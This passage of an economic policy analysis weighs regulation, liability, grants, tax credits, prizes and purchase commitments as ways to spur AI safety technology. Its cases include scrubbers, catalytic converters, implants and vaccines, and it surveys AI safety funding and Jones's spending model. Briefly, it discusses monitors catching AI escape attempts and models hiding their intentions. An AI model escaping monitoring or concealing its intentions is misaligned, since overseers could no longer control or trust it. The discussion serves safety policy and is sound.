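Studies of many industries have less consistent results. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer that found no link between companies' spending on pollution control and their patents, and a 1996 study by Lanjouw and Mody that found the two moved together with a lag of about two years. They think such broad studies miss a good deal. The patent categories Lanjouw and Mody used for industrial air pollution left out almost 94% of the sulphur dioxide control patents that Taylor and colleagues had found. But studies of single industries can mislead too, because researchers may be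 drawn to famous successes such as the scrubber and the catalytic converter. A less encouraging case is California's 1990 rule requiring zero-emission vehicles, which regulators had to scale back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price.

### The EU carbon market

The EU has limited carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 by requiring many power plants and factories to hold a permit for each ton they emit. Companies can trade these permits, so one that finds a cheap way to cut emissions can sell its spare permits or buy fewer.

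Only installations that meet certain criteria have to take part in the EU carbon market. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these criteria to estimate how the market changed companies' patenting. Its causal evidence is therefore stronger than the evidence on scrubbers or cars, which depends mostly on timing.

"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change: Evidence from the European Carbon Market" found that the European Union's carbon market increased low-carbon patents among regulated companies by as much as 10% without reducing their patents for other technologies. It found no effect on companies outside the market. If regulated companies had produced, hypothetically, a tenth of all low-carbon patents, the total would have risen by at most 1%.

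The US vehicle standards, by contrast, led outside suppliers as well as carmakers to invent, possibly because a company in the carbon market can always buy another permit, whereas a carmaker could not pay a small charge to keep selling cars that broke the limit. The AI Act could resemble either policy, since a modest fine works like the price of a permit, while the Commission's power to withdraw a model is closer to the vehicle standards.

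### Liability and medical implants

Legal pressure can also reduce invention. In the 1980s the US company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, which contained a plastic supplied by the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break apart in patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the plastic, about five cents per device.

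Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed the same course, and many suppliers stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. They had little to lose by leaving the market, since implants brought in a tiny share of their revenue.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This makes it less likely that patients losing confidence in implants caused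 the whole decline. The plastics suppliers did not invent less, because they had plenty of other customers.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract the injuries patients avoided because there were fewer new devices. The patents cover all new implants, so a 36% fall in patents does not mean that research on making implants safer fell by 36%.

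Earlier studies found that liability usually encourages research. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more of their revenue on research. In Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study, medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. They suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries.

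Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, companies introduced fewer new products of that type but did not apply for fewer patents.

A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells the same input to many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that a large claim would bankrupt. If a medical start-up paid €20,000 a year for access to a model but exposed the provider to expected legal costs of €100,000 a year, the provider might refuse to serve it. Specialists who could have built safer medical tools would then lose access to the model. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen.

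The comparison is limited because DuPont had little to do with the design of the jaw joint, whereas an AI developer trains the model and can change how it behaves. An exemption like the one Congress gave material suppliers would remove an incentive from the company that is often best able to prevent the harm. The duties in Article 55 also give a provider less reason to drop risky customers than liability for each customer's accidents would, because the duties would still apply after it dropped a few of them.

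### Invention and adoption

Some rules improve safety without leading to any invention. Arbel notes that Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in its cars in 1959, nine years before US federal law required seat belts in new cars. Three-point belts became universal only decades later. The law cannot have caused the invention, though it could help put seat belts in cars whose makers had not chosen to fit them. Scrubbers were also decades old before American rules created a market for them, but those rules led to many improvements as well.

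AI does not yet have its three-point seat belt, according to Arbel, so a law of the American kind would have less to spread.

### Conditions for rules to produce inventions

The vehicle standards set limits in grams per mile, and officials could check compliance by running a car through a standard driving test. A supplier knew what its device had to achieve and could prove to a carmaker that it worked. Most of the AI Act's duties set no numerical limit. Regulators could set one for a narrow task, such as blocking dangerous requests in a fixed test, but could hardly set one for the overall risk of a catastrophe. A poorly chosen target could also reward the wrong work. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, as Arbel points out, so a company might reach a target simply by building a more capable model.

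Regulators also need to choose the right harm, which is harder when the technology is changing. Congress regulated the same pollutant, sulphur dioxide, for decades. Bryan and Teodoridis observe that the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never mentioned large language models. They expect rules that set goals to work better than rules that prescribe methods. The vehicle case supports this, but a goal set in 2021 might have sent AI research in the wrong direction.

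Companies have to believe that the deadline is real. The 1970 law let the EPA suspend the vehicle standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, and the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records that five manufacturers applied. The 1975 models had to meet weaker interim limits, and Congress later postponed the full 90% cuts until 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Patents declined during these delays. Even so, the interim limits were strict enough to bring catalytic converters into new cars in 1975, so a postponed deadline can still force some change.

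*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the vehicle standards with a 1969 airbag mandate and argues that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects what companies develop. One difficulty is that regulators have to judge whether a company is unable or unwilling to comply. *Establishing the State of the Art* (Vinsel) describes how little information the EPA had at first. A 1969 legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls with one another, so the agency had to assess the technology itself and hold hearings.

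The AI Office would face the same problem if a developer said that no better safeguard was possible. At present it rarely has to judge such claims, because the Act does not require companies to reach a given level of safety by a given date. Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing pollution standards about every five years and tightening them as technology improves. AI models change so quickly that an AI standard would need more frequent reviews, which might make it harder for companies to plan long research projects.

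A rule is also less likely to produce inventions if companies have an easier way to comply. Power companies bought low-sulphur coal when the law allowed it, much as AI companies can limit a risky model to vetted customers.

Independent suppliers helped in both pollution cases. The number of American scrubber vendors grew from one to sixteen in the 1970s, and companies such as Corning and Engelhard developed parts for catalytic converters. Unlike the companies that had to comply, these suppliers profited from strict rules, so they had a commercial reason to tell regulators that a standard was achievable. Catalytic converter suppliers had only a few large carmakers to sell to, so the small number of leading AI developers need not prevent a similar market for safety technology.

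Outside companies can already sell AI developers tests, content filters, monitoring tools and computer security. They would find it harder to sell a new training method or a way to understand a model's internal computations, because they would need close access to models that developers guard. A rival may also be able to copy a training method from a published description, whereas a catalyst maker can patent a physical part and charge for each one. The duty to use outside evaluators could therefore help create an industry that invents better tests, but it would do less for research that only the developers can do.

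Finally, inventors need an existing technology to build on. Engineers had used scrubbers for more than 40 years before the American rules, and once a scrubber worked on one coal plant, they could adapt it to others. Developers can similarly improve AI content filters, which already work part of the time. But nobody has a reliable method for checking whether a highly capable model is hiding its intentions, and a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. If a rule demanded such a method by a fixed date, companies might discover one, but they might instead hold back their models or persuade the government to weaken the rule, as carmakers did in California.

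## What grants, tax credits, prizes and purchase commitments achieved in other fields

Public research money for scrubbers seemed to produce few patents until a rule created a market for them. Economists have tested public funding more sharply in medicine and energy, by comparing projects that narrowly won money with those that narrowly missed it. The evidence on tax credits is less direct, and the evidence on prizes and purchase commitments comes mostly from a few prominent cases.

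### Grants for medical research

The government bears the risk of failure when it funds research through a grant. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied whether grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lead private companies to patent more. Simply comparing fields that receive more and less NIH funding could mislead, because the NIH may spend more in fields where a breakthrough is near and companies would have patented anyway.

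The economists got around this problem by using the NIH's rigid funding rules. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own field, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then takes the applications relevant to its disease and funds them in rank order until its budget runs out. Whether an application near the cutoff gets funded is close to luck, because it depends partly on how unrelated committees ranked other work.

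Azoulay and colleagues give the example of two areas of cancer research that each have five $2 million grant applications close to the cutoff. On average, an area should win half of the money requested, or $5 million. One area happens to get two grants, worth $4 million, and the other gets three, worth $6 million. The second area's extra $1 million is a windfall unrelated to how promising the area is. Azoulay and colleagues compared many such windfalls with the patents that companies later obtained.

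An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The standard error is 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 5.3. A second method, which compared funding within diseases and fields over time, gave 3.2 with a much smaller standard error, but that result is more likely to be biased by the NIH favouring promising areas.

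Azoulay and colleagues checked whether public money had displaced private research by counting all the private patents in an area, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. The total rose, which would not have happened if companies had simply cut their own research when the grants arrived. This shows extra invention but not necessarily extra private spending, because companies could have spent less and got more out of each dollar. About half of the additional patents dealt with a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, which is direct evidence of knowledge spillovers.

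The benefits took a long time to appear. Only about 20% of grants awarded in the early 1980s had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had contributed to a patent on an approved drug. An extra $10 million produced 0.08 patents on drugs in late-stage trials or beyond, or one patent per $125 million. AI research moves faster than drug development, but a government that needs a particular safety method within two years would be unwise to rely on such grants alone.

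### Grants for small energy firms

The US government also gives research grants directly to companies through its Small Business Innovation Research programme. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studied the part run by the Department of Energy. Firms compete for up to $150,000 to test an idea over about nine months, and the winners can then apply for up to $1 million for a larger demonstration. Firms don't have to contribute their own money, and the government takes no shares or patent rights.

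Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, typically about ten, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, on average fewer than two. Firms just below the cutoff were therefore much like firms just above it, so Howell could treat the difference in their later outcomes as the effect of the grant.

Winning the first grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell found that winners' patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, rose by about 250%. Winners also employed about 19% more people than they otherwise would have.

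The $1 million grants achieved much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents, a far smaller gain per dollar, and had no statistically significant effect on employment, pay or revenue. Howell had too few applicants at this stage to compare firms around a cutoff, and so used a simpler comparison. That should have made the grants look more effective than they were, since stronger firms tend to win, so the weak result is more telling. The result is partly explained by which firms applied. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of Howell's research, reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply, and that a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital.

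The small grants could have worked by paying for prototypes or by signalling official approval to investors. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concludes that approval probably does not explain the effect. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors could learn little from an award. Santoleri et al. studied a European programme that gave some applicants a quality label but no money, and found that those firms did not improve.

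Economists disagree about whether these grants displace private spending. Wallsten, using data from the programme's early years, found that they replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell found no displacement on average in the Energy Department's competitions. But according to the NBER summary, displacement seems to occur among larger firms that win many awards. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by 20%.

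These findings make grants to the leading AI developers look unattractive. The energy grants helped young firms that could not raise money elsewhere. A large developer can already pay for the safety research it wants to do, so a grant might only free its own money for other projects. University groups and small companies that sell safety tools more closely resemble the firms that benefited.

Grants that relieve a cash shortage don't necessarily produce knowledge that others can use. Howell saw little sign of such spillovers in the 2014 data, though Cohen et al. (2026) point to evidence that the Energy Department's awards stimulate complementary inventions by other firms.

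The source of funding also affects who can use the results. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 US universities whose federal funding had fallen. According to the NBER summary, these researchers published less, especially basic research, and were about half as likely to found a high-tech company, but twice as likely to become inventors on a patent. Private sponsors had partly replaced the government and used contracts to keep control of the results. If society wants every developer to adopt a safety method, public funding may be worthwhile even for projects that a company would have paid for.

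Another study compared narrow and open research competitions run by the US Air Force. Winning a competition on a tightly specified topic, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, had no measurable effect on a firm's patents, its venture capital or the military's use of its technology. Winning an open competition, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force needed, increased all three. Open competitions attracted newer firms, but they also worked better among firms that entered both kinds. Officials who fund AI safety are in a similar position, because researchers often know better than they do which problems are ready to be solved.

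### Tax credits for drugs against rare diseases

With a tax credit, a company chooses a research project and pays for it, then subtracts part of the cost from its tax bill. If the research fails, the company and the government share the loss. The government does not have to pick projects, but it has to decide what spending qualifies.

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a model for proposals to subsidise AI safety research, offered a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for drugs against rare diseases. Suppose a trial costs $40 million and the credit is worth $20 million. If the drug would earn $30 million, the credit turns a $10 million loss into a $10 million gain, and the company runs the trial. If the disease is so rare that the drug would earn only $5 million, the company would still lose $15 million and does not run the trial. If the drug would earn $60 million, the company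 would have run the trial anyway, and the government spends $20 million for no extra research.

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a significant and lasting increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases. For the rarest ones, it brought only a limited, one-off addition to the stock of drugs. Yin argues that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but leaves sales revenue unchanged, so it does little where the market is tiny. Tax credits may therefore do little for the AI safety research that companies neglect most, because customers would pay almost nothing for it.

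The third case, the US Orphan Drug Act, is harder to measure. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of the law's record, counted 352 approved drugs and classed at least 9% of them as blockbusters. At least 14 of the subsidised products were old drugs that companies had discontinued. Critics see these figures as evidence that the public paid for work that would have happened anyway. The figures do not prove it, since a company cannot know in advance which drug will sell well, and an old drug may still need expensive trials before doctors can use it for a new disease. Tim Coté, who ran the office that administers the Act, told *The Scientist* in "The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25" that without the incentives "many drugs never would have been developed".

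Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, found that some companies also defined "new" rare diseases by subdividing familiar ones and developed drugs for them. An AI company could just as easily relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

The effect of the Act's tax credits is hard to isolate, because the Act also gave companies grants, fee waivers and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. Drug makers commonly call this exclusivity the most important incentive, according to The Scientist. A government could hardly copy exclusivity for AI safety, because if only one developer could use a method for seven years, all the other models would be less safe in the meantime.

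In US states that introduced tax credits for people who invest in start-ups, the number of such investments rose by about 18%, according to the NBER summary, but Howell and colleagues found no increase in new high-tech firms or in jobs. Many investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway, often in companies run by relatives or in which they were insiders. Professional investors looking for one huge success hardly responded. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Leading AI developers may think about research budgets in much the same way.

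A tax credit that applies only to spending above the previous year's, like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for AI, would reduce payments for existing work. But companies could still relabel other work as safety work, and a company whose safety budget was already growing would receive the credit for growth it had planned.

### Prizes for driverless cars and automatic software repair

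Competitors for a prize bear most of the risk, but the funder has to describe success precisely. Britain's Board of Longitude did this after 1714 by offering prizes for a way to calculate a ship's longitude to within one degree (*How to start an advance market commitment*, Works in Progress, 2024).

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. It doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's vehicle came first in just under seven hours.

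The prize money explains only part of this effort. If each of the 23 finalists in 2005 had an equal chance of winning, the $2 million prize had an expected value of about $87,000 per team, far less than a serious entry cost. Universities and sponsors paid most of the costs, and the teams also competed for prestige and for the chance to prove their ideas. Such a prize is good value for the funder, but it depends on attracting people who have other reasons to take part.

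DARPA had no comparison group, and sensors and computers were improving anyway, so nobody can say how much later driverless cars would have arrived without the races. The races did bring together people who went on to build the industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later led Google's driverless car project, which began in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, did not offer fully driverless rides to the public until 2020. The prize paid for a demonstration, and private investors who expected a large market funded the 15 years of development that followed.

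The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is much closer to AI safety technology. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA paid out $29.5 million in three stages. It gave seven small companies $1 million each in advance so they could afford to compete, paid each of the seven finalists $2 million, and awarded the top three a combined $8.5 million. The first payment was push funding and the other two were pull funding.

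DARPA could score the entries because it had planted the flaws itself. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and correctly repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not known about. The average cost was about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. Commercial language models also improved a lot during that year, so the prize accounts for only part of the gain.

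The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, which deals with the spillover by paying inventors to give their work away. But free tools still take time to install, and software maintainers have to check each repair. DARPA therefore offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on.

### The $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines

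In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that the disease killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, three economists who had helped design the scheme, review the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

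The commitment was meant to solve a bargaining problem like the one in Tsoy's model, where the provider invests before it negotiates. Once a vaccine and a factory exist, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that foresees this will build a factory that is too small or not build one at all.

Gavi, the international alliance that buys the vaccines, set a maximum price of $3.50 a dose and a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that joined had to promise a fixed annual supply for ten years, and its share of the target determined its share of the $1.5 billion. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could earn a quarter of the money, or $375 million. Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the company received $7 for those and no more than $3.50 for the rest.

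Linking the money to supply was important. Kremer and colleagues point out that if Gavi had simply added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected the whole fund. Building a larger factory would only have let the supplier collect it sooner.

The companies bore the risk that their vaccines would fail or that countries would not want them. Recipient countries had to pay a small part of the price, so a company would have earned nothing from a vaccine that met the written criteria but that no country wanted.

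GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, and both later increased their supply. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

### How much the commitment itself caused

The vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have received a vaccine without the commitment, although Works in Progress credits the commitment with saving all of them. If 80% would have received one anyway, for example, the commitment saved 140,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without the commitment. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding up adoption made the commitment worthwhile.

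Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. But one comparison between two vaccines cannot rule out other explanations. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* notes that a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization and other support programmes also helped, and that nobody can attribute the results exclusively to the commitment. The outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* wanted the economists' estimates checked for robustness.

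The charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objects that the scheme did not speed up research at all. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that companies were already developing versions for the strains common in poor countries. About 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

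Gavi (2020) announced that the vaccine purchase commitment had "achieved everything it set out to do". The final evaluation that Gavi later commissioned was less favourable. It found no evidence that research on vaccines already in development had sped up, though companies did invent multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. According to the evaluation, the commitment expanded supply and probably raised coverage, but demand would plausibly have been high anyway.

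There is also a dispute about whether donors paid too much. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 at $2 a dose, which MSF sees as evidence that the original suppliers could have accepted less. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one of them probably would have. But they argue that donors could not have known this at the start, and that many people would have died if suppliers had refused. They calculate that offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have made sense only if the risk of refusal was below a threshold of between 0.5% and 25%, depending on how much good the savings could have done elsewhere.

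The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a purchase commitment can expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but it provides little evidence about whether one can bring about an invention. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) make a similar distinction in theory in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. When a product is close to market, the main task is to get companies to build enough capacity, whereas a distant product still needs the research. They conclude that the best design differs markedly between the two.

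Frontier, a fund that companies set up in 2022 to buy permanent carbon removal, comes closer to testing whether purchase commitments lead to invention. It began with $925 million and had grown to $1.8 billion by August 2026, according to the think tank CGD. In an anonymous survey of one group of its suppliers, 71% of founders said Frontier's launch played a role in their decision to start a company. That is encouraging, but Frontier pays these founders' companies, and the survey left out people who had not started one. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) see strong promise in such commitments but think they need other policies alongside them.

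### Whether AI safety technology has a definable product and buyers

The four instruments require different amounts of knowledge from the funder. A grant-maker has to find capable researchers who lack money, but can largely let them choose their topics. A government offering a tax credit has to distinguish safety research from ordinary product development, and companies benefit only if they make enough profit to owe tax or can receive the credit in cash. A prize requires a fair test and competitors who can afford to enter. A purchase commitment also requires a test, along with a product description that will remain sensible for years and someone who will use the product.

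Works in Progress suggests that a purchase commitment suits a problem when inventors are unsure that anyone will buy the product, when the funder can describe the product but doesn't know who will invent it, and when the product will need further support after it is invented. AI safety technology often meets the first condition, because customers would pay little for some of it.

Some tools also meet the second. In the earlier example of a million monitored test runs, the monitor caught all ten real escape attempts but raised about 10,000 false alarms. A contract could require a monitor that catches at least nine of the ten and wrongly flags no more than 0.01% of the other runs, or about 100. A buyer could check this by planting escape attempts, much as DARPA planted flaws. But the contract would have to cover models that do not yet exist, and nobody can yet write a reliable test of whether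 a method can tell when a model is hiding its intentions.

Kremer and colleagues expect companies with a nearly finished product to lobby for criteria that fit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. In AI, the companies best able to advise a government on the criteria are often those that would sell or use the product.

The obvious buyers are the developers, but there are only a few large ones, and they may prefer to build their own tools. Governments and the businesses that build on the models could buy tests and content filters, but they would have no use for a new training method.

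Unlike vaccines, software also costs almost nothing to copy, so it needs no factory. The pneumococcal scheme did best at expanding manufacturing capacity, which AI safety tools mostly don't need. If a tool would spread by itself once invented, a prize would be simpler than a purchase commitment.

A purchase commitment becomes more useful when adoption is expensive. In the three-firm example, development costs €60 million, and each firm loses €10 million by adopting the method. A government could promise €30 million for each firm that installs a working version, with €20 million going to the inventor and €10 million to the firm. It would pay nothing if the research failed. If all three firms installed the method, the government would spend €90 million to cover both development and adoption, and the public would avoid €150 million of harm.

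That calculation treats adoption as a one-time expense. If the method also slowed the model down or cost money to run every year, firms might drop it once the payments ended. Similarly, few companies will pay for carbon removal unless a government makes them. Frontier spends much of its time campaigning for policies that would create a lasting market for it. A legal duty to use the state of the art could create such a market for AI safety tools.

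## How much is spent on AI safety research and how much would be worth spending

Governments, charities and AI companies pay for outside research on AI safety, mostly through grants. Their largest recent commitments range from tens of millions of dollars to $160 million. Economic estimates of how much would be worth spending are in the billions of dollars or far higher, but they depend heavily on how much risk the money would remove.

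### Money committed so far

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by the time AISI named the first 60 recipients, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million.

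The average grant was about £450,000. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how a system's memory could be designed to influence its behaviour. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

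AISI said at the time that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, the Alignment Project had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

The main American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will pay for university-led research on interpreting AI systems, controlling them, and defending them against attacks. NSF says a nonprofit will run the forum that chooses and manages the projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* justifies the programme on the grounds that companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. However, the programme concentrates on national security, and DARPA's public description does not give a total budget.

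The largest single grant is the $160 million that Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder, committed in July 2026 to Resolution, a nonprofit set up the month before to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the grant is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project.

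Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Although part of the grant is conditional, it is push funding because Resolution does not have to solve anything to receive the money.

Other grants are smaller. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has given more than $10 million to 27 safety projects. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has raised more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur". That condition is meant to avoid paying companies or universities for work they had already planned.

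### What the EU funds

Rehse, Valet and Walter based their complaint about EU funding on a December 2024 review of individual programmes. Besides the programmes already described, they reviewed the European Innovation Council and InvestEU, two general sources of finance that did not focus on safety, and the Common European Data Spaces, which make data easier to obtain.

These judgements concern the purpose of each programme. The EU may still have funded some safety projects through general AI programmes. The review also does not cover programmes the EU has started since 2024. The Alignment Project's list of funders, which is more recent, is consistent with the review. It includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, but no EU institution or member state government.

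The United States has therefore started with research funding and the EU with regulation. The US government announced AI Forge in the same action plan that told agencies to remove regulatory barriers, and there is no federal duty to use the results of the safety research it funds. The EU has duties, but in 2024 it had no programme specifically for inventing better ways to meet them. In the example of the three firms, each policy failed when used alone.

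### Why nobody has a reliable total

Adding up the announced grants would count some money twice. OpenAI's $7.5 million is part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Resolution plans to pass some of its grant on to other researchers. The commitments also cover different periods, and Resolution may not receive the last $52 million.

Leading AI companies probably spend far more on their own safety research than outside researchers receive, but they don't have to publish the figures. Even if they published them, they might define safety differently. One company could include the staff who answer complaints about its chatbot, while another could count only research on controlling future models.

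Estimates of public spending also depend on what counts as safety research. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, broke down the US National Science Foundation's spending on AI research. About 6% went to robustness, meaning whether a system still works under unusual conditions or attack. Interpretability and fairness each received about 2%, and methods that protect personal data had grown to about 5%. Safety research's share is therefore about 2% if only interpretability counts, or about 15% if all four categories count and do not overlap.

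For a sense of scale, CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts federal spending on all non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year.

### Jones's calculation for existential risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous, so a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile.

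US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000.

Jones imagines a society that can spend its income on consumption or on reducing the risk of extinction. It should keep moving money towards safety until the last dollar is worth as much in lives saved as it would have been in consumption. That condition can be written as

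s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by annual consumption. The remaining term, η, measures how well the spending works: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Annual consumption per person is about $56,000, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones uses cautious figures of 1% for the risk and 0.01 for η. Multiplying these by 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income, or roughly $500 billion for the United States.

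The full model adds diminishing returns. Part of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and the rest gets harder to remove as spending grows. After society has spent g years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

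Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending in Jones's results, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
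| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Society also values future people, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Better technology can let society spend less and still end up safer, for example when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

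### A problem with the units

These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $33,000, or 0.6 years' consumption.

The March 2025 version appears to mix two units of time. It treats ten years of income as one unit when calculating what the spending buys, but it measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year units. With that correction, the best spending is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 2.7%.

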